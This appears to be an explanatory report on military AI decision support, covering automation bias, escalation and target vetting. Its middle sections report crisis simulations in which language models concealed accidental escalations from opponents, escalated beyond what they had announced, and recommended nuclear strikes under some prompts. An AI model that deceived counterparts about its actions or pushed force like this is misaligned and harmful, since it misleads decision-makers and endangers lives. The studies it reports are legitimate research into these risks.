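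Misperception is common and often has no consequences. It becomes miscalculation only when a correct estimate would have led to a different choice. In "Misperception and the Causes of War" (1983), Jack Levy looked for the errors most likely to matter, and separated errors about an adversary's capabilities from errors about its intentions. A leader who exaggerates a rival's hostility may strike first out of fear, and one who underrates its strength may start a war expecting an easy win, but exaggerating its strength often makes a leader more careful. Software that counts weapons mainly informs estimates of strength, but people can easily draw conclusions about intentions from it, as the KGB's analysts did with their computer's score.

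In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why leaders who make no psychological mistakes would still fight. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would usually do better with a settlement that reflects the war's likely outcome. One of his answers is that each government has private information about its own forces and resolve, and a reason to mislead the other about them, since looking stronger or more determined can bring a better deal.

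Better surveillance could therefore prevent some wars by revealing forces that a rival would otherwise underestimate. But satellite images cannot show how much a president is willing to lose over an island, and a leader who is bluffing will try to produce the signs that a program is designed to detect.

### When an error changes a decision

Suppose a government has to decide whether to put its forces on alert. The rule for passing on a doubtful warning works here too, with harm to the country in place of blame for the official. If *C_a* is the cost of acting when there is no attack, and *C_m* the cost of failing to act when there is one, acting is the better choice when the probability of an attack, *p*, is high enough that

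p > C_a / (C_a + C_m)

If a missed attack would cost four times as much as a needless alert, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 percent.

Suppose an official would put the chance of an attack at 10 percent, and a program puts it at 40 percent because its data are faulty. If the official gives the program a weight of *w*, the combined estimate in percent is 10 + 30*w*, which passes the threshold for acting, 20, when *w* is more than one-third. Logg and colleagues measured weights of 0.30 for advice attributed to people and 0.45 for the same advice attributed to an algorithm. With those weights, the official would wait if the program's figure were attributed to people, because the estimate would be 19 percent, and act if it were attributed to an algorithm, because the estimate would be 23.5 percent.

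The national security professionals in that research gave little weight to either, so the example shows how deference could tip a decision but not how often it does.

The same faulty report would not change the decision if the official's own estimate were 1 percent, because even a weight of 0.45 would raise it only to 18.6 percent. It also would not matter if the official started at 30 percent and was going to order the alert anyway. Errors matter most when an estimate is already near the threshold, which is more likely in a crisis than in an ordinary week. The threshold also depends on the action. Boarding a suspicious ship should require much stronger evidence than following it, and counting a report twice can make the evidence seem strong enough.

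The rule assumes that acting would prevent the whole loss and that the government must choose at once. If the government can wait an hour and check, the loss from waiting is much smaller than C_m, and waiting is often the best option.

### False alarms, missed warnings and overconfidence

A biased input can cause a false alarm by pushing an estimate over the threshold, or a missed warning by keeping it below. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a government that wants fewer of both needs better evidence or better judgment.

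Distrust of machines can also cause missed warnings. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with US national security experts, who were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. This caution would prevent action on a false alarm, but it could leave forces unprepared if the intelligence was right. The result counts against the claim that officials give machine reports extra weight, at least when they are considering the use of force.

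Overconfidence works through bargaining. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, a war would cost each side 10, and each really has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both would accept any division that gives them more than 40. Now suppose faulty data convince one government that its chance of winning is 75 percent. It will hold out for at least

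0.75 × 100 − 10 = 65

The other government still wants at least 40. Together they demand 105, and there is only 100 to divide.

If the overconfident government had made a smaller error and put its chances at 65 percent, the two demands would have totaled 95, leaving room for a deal. In this model, a settlement becomes impossible only when the two sides' combined overconfidence exceeds their combined costs of war. Nuclear war would do both sides far more harm than any territory is worth, so even certainty of victory could not make it attractive. It is more likely to start through an accident or because leaders fear that the other side is about to strike first.

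### Accidents that look deliberate

An accident can mislead an adversary whose intelligence is accurate. If a drone strays over a border and fires because of a software fault, the other government sees a real attack and has to work out whether anybody ordered it.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also asked their experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved. Since they were judging an accident, this result is about blame rather than misread intentions. They may have blamed the rival for using a weapon it couldn't control, and that judgment, though harsh, isn't necessarily mistaken.

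In a brief for Erskine's collection, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks likewise warns that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error. If so, a system that makes the same number of mistakes as the people it replaces would still make a crisis more dangerous.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built accidents into a nuclear crisis game between language models. When a player chose an action at the nuclear end of the game's scale, it had a 5 to 15 percent chance of coming out more extreme than intended, and only that player knew when this happened. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne sees this as the *fundamental attribution error*, the habit of explaining what others do by their character instead of their circumstances.

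The opponents may have been reasonable to assume that the escalation was deliberate. One of the models, Claude, went further than it had announced in 70 percent of its mid-level moves, far more often than accidents alone could explain, so an opponent that made this assumption about Claude would usually have been right. It is more worrying that the models that had accidents didn't disclose them. A government whose weapon misfires has a strong reason to say so at once, although its rival may not believe it, since a deliberate attacker could say the same.

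### When each side takes the other's reaction as confirmation

Suppose country A's software wrongly reports that country B may be preparing to attack, and A disperses its aircraft as a precaution. B notices and disperses its own. A's software detects this and raises its estimate of the likelihood of an attack, although B was only reacting to A.

To put numbers on it, let A start with a 10 percent chance that B means to attack. If B did mean to attack, it would disperse its aircraft 90 percent of the time. In the peacetime records that trained the software, a peaceful B did so only 10 percent of the time. The software therefore calculates

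(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 percent

But a peaceful B that has just watched A disperse its aircraft might do the same 80 percent of the time. The right answer is then

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 11 percent

To make a correct estimate, the software needs a record of state A's own moves and some idea of how they look to state B. A military may keep its own plans in a separate system from its intelligence on the enemy, with stricter limits on who can see them.

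Whether such reactions die out depends on how strong they are. Suppose a false alarm leads A to raise its alert level by *e*. B answers every rise with *b* times as much, and A answers B's rises with *a* times as much. If ab is less than 1, A's total rise is

e(1 + ab + (ab)² + …) = e / (1 − ab)

In the model, if each side raises its alert level by half the rise it sees in the other's, A's level ends up 1.3 times as far above normal as the first false alarm took it. If each responds with 90 percent of the rise it sees, the multiple is 5.3. If each more than matches the other's rise, the alert levels increase without limit.

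Software could strengthen reactions by counting each one as new evidence, or weaken them by showing that the other side's response was predictable. It could also speed up the exchange and leave less time for a phone call. Deeks lists unintended interaction between two AI systems as one way a state could use force by mistake, but the argument for this kind of spiral so far rests on theory.

### Whether language models advise escalation

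So far the software has only supplied estimates. Language models can also recommend what to do, and if their advice leans towards force, an official who defers to them could escalate even with perfect data.

The early evidence was worrying but limited. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. All five escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated later. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in roughly one or two of every thousand actions. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack.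 Such attacks made up about 7 percent of its actions.

Some of the countries' goals conflicted from the start, so an entirely peaceful game might have been unlikely whoever played. Because no people played the same game, it is impossible to tell whether the models were more aggressive than diplomats would have been.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional confrontation between the United States and China near Taiwan. They also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

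Payne cites this study as showing that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but its results are more mixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive when they first wrote out a discussion among the team members, which brought them closer to the human teams. Even human teams that had chosen de-escalation in the first move took aggressive action in the second 65 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-4o.

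Describing every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" also made no significant difference to what the team did. A minister who used such a model to rehearse how different rivals might react could get much the same reaction for each one.

#### Nuclear crisis games in 2026

Payne's games used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time led fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, which totaled 329 turns. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models could also choose from eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but they never chose any. Threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

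Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. But the games with deadlines also had different plots, including one about the survival of the regime, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the plot.

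Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, while in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the game's accident rule escalated to all-out war. Payne describes all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice in some footnotes, but says in the main text that it was not. A forum post mocked the excited coverage of the study with the headline *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* than by AI decision, which technically matches the results of these three games.

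The players had to predict each other's next move, so the games also tested how well models read an adversary. On an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points on average, Gemini overestimated it by 55, and Claude had almost no bias. Claude still misjudged its opponent badly in one game. It was far ahead with one turn left and took an earlier unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won.

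All of this happened in a game that rewarded players for gaining territory. It shows what models may do when someone tells them to win, which isn't the same as what they would advise a worried government to do.

#### The same model in different tests

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing advice. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them much more often, and threats and use together made up 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model.

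All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once wouldn't notice this variation. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Some of that gap could reflect real differences in the two countries' strategies.

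Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. The fixed options in their questions also left out much of diplomacy, such as private signals, talks with allies and requests for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation.

Touchent (2026) got very different results in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. Nine models each advised a fictional country that could destroy a far less heavily armed rival with no risk of nuclear retaliation. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93 to 100 percent of runs, even when its side was already winning easily.

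GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in one test and almost always did in another. In Payne's games, it stopped short of all-out war until an accident took it past that point. These tests show that whoever writes the prompt has a great deal of influence over the advice, and a more senior official may never see that prompt. They don't support a general claim that language models lean towards escalation.

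Language can also affect whether a model recommends a launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese when its side was winning easily. In another test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, and the launch rate fell from 93 to 37 percent. Most of the other models showed no such effect, usually because they launched nearly every time in any language. Still, two allies who asked the same model the same question in their own languages could receive opposite advice, and each might think it had consulted a neutral source.

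### Could AI help leaders see the other side's fear?

Holmes and Wheeler hope that AI could help leaders exercise what they call *security dilemma sensibility*, which means noticing an adversary's fear and recognising that their own actions may have contributed to it. In their brief for Erskine's collection, they suggest that AI could search historical and current data for patterns that human analysts would overlook. They also warn that relying on AI too much could replace the personal contact through which leaders come to trust each other.

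In the example of the dispersed aircraft, the difference between 50 and 11 percent comes entirely from considering what the other side has just seen. A tired staff might forget to do this, but a program could remind them every time by listing the past week's exercises, flights and speeches as they would appear from the rival capital. Most of the necessary data would be the government's own.

Detecting fear in a rival's behaviour would be harder, because frightened governments and aggressive ones often do the same things. A program could learn the difference from past crises only if someone had reliably recorded what each government felt, and historians still disagree about what the Soviet government felt during Able Archer forty years ago.

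Recognising the other side's fear also doesn't guarantee restraint, in models or in people. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides might be misreading defensive preparations as plans for a first strike, and de-escalated. In another, it called the situation an extremely dangerous spiral, then escalated massively because backing down would have looked weak.

### Miscalculation without machines

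People have also misjudged crises without relying on machines. In 1973, Israel's military intelligence knew that Egypt and Syria had massed forces near Israel's borders. But its analysts were convinced that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. They took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise and rated war as unlikely until the last hours. The two countries attacked on 6 October, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

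An earlier false alarm had made things worse. Israel had raised its readiness that spring, against the advice of its military intelligence chief, Eli Zeira, who thought war unlikely. No attack came, so Zeira's judgment looked better than it was. People can evidently come to trust a colleague's record too much, just as they can a machine's.

In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles. Claims about mobile biological laboratories had come largely from one informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence was handling. Iraq also fits Fearon's theory because, according to the American investigators who searched the country after the invasion, Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons.

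The invasion of Iraq was less clearly a miscalculation in the strict sense, because the American government had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam and might have invaded anyway. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Jervis thought better analysis would have made the intelligence agencies less certain but would not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

AI might have helped more in 1973 than in 2003. The Israelis had good evidence and explained it away, so a program without their theory about Egypt might have given the build-up more weight. It might also have warned of war at every earlier exercise. In Iraq, some of the evidence was bad, and a program given a dozen official reports containing Curveball's claims could easily have rated them as more reliable.

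### What a fair comparison would need

A machine helps if people judge better with it than they would have from the same data without it, which is the human baseline. Showing that the machine or people make mistakes doesn't settle this. A fair test would give comparable groups the same information and the same time, and let only some of them use the software. Another group should get the software's advice under a human adviser's name, to separate the value of the advice from deference to its source. Some cases should include data faults that the screen doesn't show.

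None of the tests of language models focused on whether people judge more accurately with a model than without one. Lamparth and colleagues compared human teams with models that replaced them, not with teams that used a model. Whyte's simulations compared professionals with and without AI support, but measured their behavior more than their accuracy. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' choices with what governments did in real territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Those decisions provide a baseline with real stakes, but governments didn't always make the right choice.

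Another drawback of using past crises as test cases is that language models have been trained on accounts of them. A model that correctly warns of war when shown the Egyptian build-up of October 1973 may just be repeating the outcome from its training data. There are also far too few past crises to detect a modest difference in error rates. If people alone misjudged 10 percent of cases and people with AI misjudged 7 percent, a study would need about 1,350 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

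Researchers will therefore have to rely mostly on invented crises, preferably with players like those in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a set of wargames for people with at least ten years' experience in national security. The designers of an invented crisis also know whether the adversary meant to attack.

The score should take account of what each kind of error costs. Suppose an attack is coming in 2 percent of cases. People alone miss 20 percent of attacks and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the quiet cases. With AI, they miss only 10 percent of attacks but raise false alarms in 8 percent of quiet cases. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed attack costs 10, the average cost per case is

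people alone: 0.02 × 0.20 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.089  
people with AI: 0.02 × 0.10 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.098

The software halves the number of missed attacks but still leaves the government slightly worse off. It becomes worthwhile only if a missed attack is more than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Israel in 1973, with a small standing army and enemies on two borders, might well have accepted that trade-off. Two nuclear powers that watch each other's alerts might reject it, since a false alarm on one side can set off a real one on the other. A fair test for them would need players on both sides, because software that makes one government's estimates more accurate could also make it react faster and more strongly to everything its rival does.

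## Measures against misplaced deference, and how well they work

Making officials more suspicious of machines is fairly easy, but it can make their decisions worse. Suppose a program contradicts an official on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 90 of them. An official who follows the program 80 percent of the time gets 26 answers wrong, 8 from accepting bad advice and 18 from rejecting good advice. If a course on the dangers of AI lowers that rate to 50 percent for good and bad advice alike, the official gets 50 wrong, 5 from accepting bad advice and 45 from rejecting good advice.

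A useful measure therefore has to help people tell good reports from bad ones, or stop the bad ones from reaching them. Some measures try to weaken users' belief that machines are objective and reduce the extra weight they may give machines as a result. Others try to improve the faulty data or strengthen the checks that a crisis weakens.

### Training and test records

The most encouraging evidence for training comes from the West Point cadets, who followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as young members of the public. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and nobody chose at random which of them would learn about AI. By the study's rough count, the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did.

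The better-controlled experiments are small. In 2008, J. Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during practice later checked more of its advice, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis. This suggests that a training course should let people catch the system making mistakes, as NORAD's staff did every few days.

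Putting all 100,000 Maven users through the Army's planned eight-hour course would take 800,000 working hours, or about 400 years of full-time work. At least half of the users joined in 2026. Harper quotes a Pentagon official as saying that people who see Maven's power "want to sign up as quickly as they can", so many could easily get access before they are trained.

Training also goes out of date when the software changes. Kahn and colleagues' CSET brief on automation bias describes how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were relying too much on its steering software. Tesla fixed this with a software update that added alerts and checks. It gave drivers written notes they could skip and no training, and the American regulator opened a new investigation four months later. Boeing told pilots too little about new flight-control software on the 737 Max, which contributed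 to two crashes that killed 346 people.

Telling users how a system performed in tests should help them more than a general warning, because it gives them a reason to trust one system and doubt another. The cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested, but they received only that assurance and no error rate.

A real test record can mislead too if the tests were few or easy. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* tests, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 100 perfect tests, it might still be wrong 3 percent of the time, and ruling out an error rate above 1 percent takes about 300 tests without a mistake. The tests also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the system, since tests on up-to-date records don't show how it handles outdated ones.

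### Judging before looking

Another measure is to make people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so an agency that lets its staff choose their software may end up without these designs.

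Asking people to make a judgment before they see a machine's advice can also make them stubborn. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. For an official in a crisis, going without a second opinion could be worse than deferring too readily to the machine.

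The experiments with cadets, the public and national security professionals can't show whether judging before seeing the machine's answer reduces deference, because every participant judged first. If it does, those experiments may understate how much people defer when the answer appears before they have thought about the question. Maven's yellow boxes, for instance, are already on the image when the user opens it.

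Before opening the machine's assessment, an official can write down how likely an attack seems. This takes a minute and leaves a record of how far the assessment changed the official's mind.

Explaining a machine's output is a more popular but riskier remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs prompt people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or took too much effort to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

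That could happen with a target list. A system's explanation for recommending a building might be that the official database lists it as a naval facility, it stands next to a naval base, and several earlier reviews left the label unchanged. All of this was true of the school in Minab. A link to a recent picture would have been more useful, because a user who opened it would have seen a sports field.

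### Showing the age of data, and linking databases

Users can't allow for old data if the screen doesn't show how old the data is. Each item should carry at least two dates, one for the latest image and one for the last time somebody checked what the building was for. A single date can mislead because the image may be newer than the label, as was probably the case at Minab.

Showing the dates of data is easy, but people can ignore them, as senior commanders reportedly did with warnings about outdated intelligence on Iran. Too many warnings can also hide the important one. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 shut off over the Atlantic in 2009, the flight computer produced so many alerts that the pilots struggled to work out what was happening, and the plane crashed.

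Kahn and colleagues explain in the CSET brief that aircraft makers have two ways of dealing with a pilot who ignores a warning. Airbus sets hard limits, so the software prevents the pilot from doing certain dangerous things. Boeing sets soft limits, which the pilot can override. Both companies' planes are very safe, so neither approach is clearly better.

A date on a target record is a soft limit. A hard limit would keep any record older than, say, five years off a strike list until someone rechecked it. This would have kept the Minab record off the list whichever date the software used, because even the imagery was reportedly seven years old. It would also delay strikes on many good targets. That delay seems acceptable for buildings that have stood in the same place for decades, but a missile launcher that is about to move would need a different rule.

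The case for linking databases is unusually strong, because a government system already held the missing fact about Minab but was not linked to the target database. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link.

Links between databases can spread errors as well as corrections. If one database copies a wrong entry from another, their agreement will falsely corroborate the error for a user who consults both. The copied entry should therefore keep a record of its source, so that users can see that both databases rely on the same analyst. Agencies would also have to let more people see some secret information, which they have good reasons to resist.

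### Letting a system decline to answer

A system can also refuse to answer when it isn't sure enough, and pass the question to a person. Let *E* be the cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of asking an analyst. If the system's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected cost of using it is (1 − *p*)*E*. The system should answer only if this is less than *R*, which means

p > 1 − R/E

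If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as asking an analyst, the threshold is 0.95.

Language models can avoid many errors by declining to answer some questions. In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost all the questions and got 75 percent of the set wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent and got 26 percent wrong. It gave almost as many right answers as the older model (22 percent against 24), so it had mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong. OpenAI argued that developers encourage guessing when they score models only on right answers.

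But a system that declines only when its own confidence is low won't catch a stale record. In the earlier example, the system gave a barracks a score of 0.97, above the threshold of 0.95, but the real chance that the label was right was about 0.90 because nobody had checked the record for seven years. To decline in this case, the system would have to take the record's age into account.

A chatbot that refuses too often is also a problem, because an officer who needs an answer in ten minutes may turn to another that always gives one.

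### Sourcing rules for AI-written reports

American intelligence agencies already have common standards for analysis that a careful reader would want an AI-written report to meet. They adopted these standards, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, after their mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations.

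The directive also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst might think an attack is unlikely but have low confidence in that judgment because the evidence is thin. A machine's confidence score can add to the confusion. If a system labels an object a truck with a confidence score of 0.91, the score is a likelihood, but a reader could take the word "confidence" to mean that the evidence is solid.

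If the analyst who reported on the Chinese ship had applied these rules to the chatbot's work, the report would have said which documents the claim about the cargo came from and that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion. The officers planning the boarding might then have gone back to the manifest before any aircraft took off.

A chatbot can easily write a convincing source statement, so the rule has to require a person to open each document and confirm that it supports the claim. A chatbot can write a report with 20 claims in seconds, but checking them at five minutes each takes 100 minutes. In an emergency, the analyst could limit the check to the claims on which the decision depends.

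Reviewers may also disagree about whether a report meets the standards. In 2019, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 trained people use the directive's criteria to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable, but averages across several people were reliable. The researchers recommended at least three raters per report, which few offices could manage in a crisis.

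### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Organisations can also influence how much their staff defer. The CSET brief by Kahn and colleagues compares two air-defence systems that work similarly, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Operators of either system can identify aircraft and approve each shot themselves, or let the system do both while they watch and stop it if necessary.

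The Army preferred the automatic mode because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the Army's rote drills gave operators too little practice using their judgment.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the plane as a missile of the kind that homes in on radar. British investigators thought the plane's identification equipment had probably failed. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. (In the third friendly-fire incident, an American fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, so it shows nothing about how far Patriot's operators trusted their system.)

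A Pentagon advisory board concluded in 2005 that a chain of human and machine failures had caused these incidents. It criticised Patriot's displays and software, and the way the Army operated the system. Keeping a person in charge of the final step had not been enough to prevent the incidents. One researcher said that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

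The Navy's measures favoured human judgment. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment used to request an aircraft's identity may not be working, and advises sending other aircraft to check visually.

The manual adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This rule treats missing data as evidence of hostility. A friendly plane whose equipment had failed, as the Tornado's probably had, would be in as much danger from a crew following the manual as from a Patriot battery. The manual came out three years after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, so it can't explain what the ship's crew did.

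The comparison suggests that training and standing orders affect how people use nearly identical machines, but it doesn't show which service had the safer policy. Although the Vincennes killed far more people than the Patriot shootdowns did, there were too few accidents to tell much about the underlying risk, and the two services faced different threats. The brief recommends that organisations match their rules to what the system can do and to their own goals, and review those rules when the technology changes. For air defence, this could mean firing automatically at ballistic missiles but having a person identify anything that might be a plane.

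### Vetting and responsibility

The US military could make target vetting compulsory instead of optional. According to Albergotti, reviewers also normally look at targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare satellite images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

Vetting mainly requires staff. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 records on a target list are old, and rechecking each takes half an hour. Ten people could finish those 150 hours of work in two days, but one person would need almost four weeks. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command has cut its civilian harm reduction team from ten people to one. The Decoder reports that targeting specialists were already scarce in 2017, when Shanahan, the general who once ran Project Maven,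 could barely find people to fill such jobs.

A compulsory check can still become a formality. In June 2026, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to using AI to choose and attack targets. They argued that human approval could amount to "rubber-stamping", according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026).

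Managers can test whether reviewers are really checking by planting errors for them to find. Airport security services use software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and records how many the screeners find. A military could do the same by planting wrong records in a practice copy of a target list. If reviewers approve most of the wrong records, the check isn't working. The practice copy would have to be kept from anyone who could order a strike from it.

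An office can require two sources for a serious claim, but the rule does little unless someone confirms that the sources are independent. To do that, someone has to trace both reports back to the original sensor, informant or document, and a commander has to be willing to wait for the answer.

Making a named person responsible for a decision can also reduce errors. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A ministry would likewise need to hold officials accountable for one of these, because an official who is accountable only for following procedure may adopt the machine's recommendation as the choice that is easy to defend.

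Kahn expects militaries to assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems as they already do when a ship runs aground. But a ship's log records who was in command, whereas the US military couldn't say whether AI had played a part in its 2024 strikes in Iraq, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Without a record of what the system recommended, who saw it and what they checked, investigators can't tell misplaced deference from an ordinary mistake.

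### What changed after Minab

Since the strike on the school, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets.

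These changes address the right problem, since public listings and newer images could have revealed the school. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that civilian protection has also become part of Palantir's sales pitch. This may help. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser, told O'Connor that militaries seldom get tools for preventing civilian harm because they seldom ask for them.

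A sceptic could object that an AI that checks another AI's data may share its blind spots. Let *s* be the share of bad records for which the checker relies on the same wrong information, so that it can't catch them, and let *m* be the share of the others that it misses. The total share it misses is

s + (1 − s)m

Suppose a list contains 20 bad records and *m* is 10 percent. A checker with completely separate information would miss 2. If it shared the wrong information in half of the cases, it would miss 11. A second AI checker with the same information would reduce that only to about 10, even if the two made their other mistakes independently.

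The strength of the objection therefore depends much more on where the checker gets its information than on how advanced the checker is. The objection is strong against a checker that rereads the same database, or that learned to recognise barracks from the same wrong labels, but weak against one that brings in a new satellite image or a public map.

Public maps also have gaps, especially in poor or closed countries, and an adversary can label a barracks as a clinic. A listing that suggests a target is a school should be enough to pause a strike while a person checks, but a missing listing shouldn't be treated as evidence that a site has no civilian use.

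Maven still can't correct the official database. If Maven flags a building and the analyst removes it from one day's list, the wrong label could remain in the database and appear in the next plan. The analyst's note from 2019 was lost in much the same way. The Yeshiva World reports that some officials and outside experts still fear that bad intelligence will cause deadly errors.

Nobody has published figures on how many bad records the new features have caught or how many false warnings they have raised. Lewis thinks such measurement matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He told O'Connor that "if you don't assess the effects", you can't tell whether the tools are making things better or worse.

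### The Washington hearing and the international texts

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed decision support systems among the technologies changing how armed forces behave. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon or Palantir.

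Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, so "mistakes will be made". If that is right, an order to keep a human involved won't help much unless it also guarantees that person time to review the intelligence. The commission can draw attention to the problem but can't pass legislation.

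The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Under this declaration, which isn't legally binding, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but China and Russia had not.

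The other text comes from UN talks on autonomous weapons. The provisional draft of May 2025 would have states take steps to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The drafting group was due to report to a conference of the treaty's members in 2026. It works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

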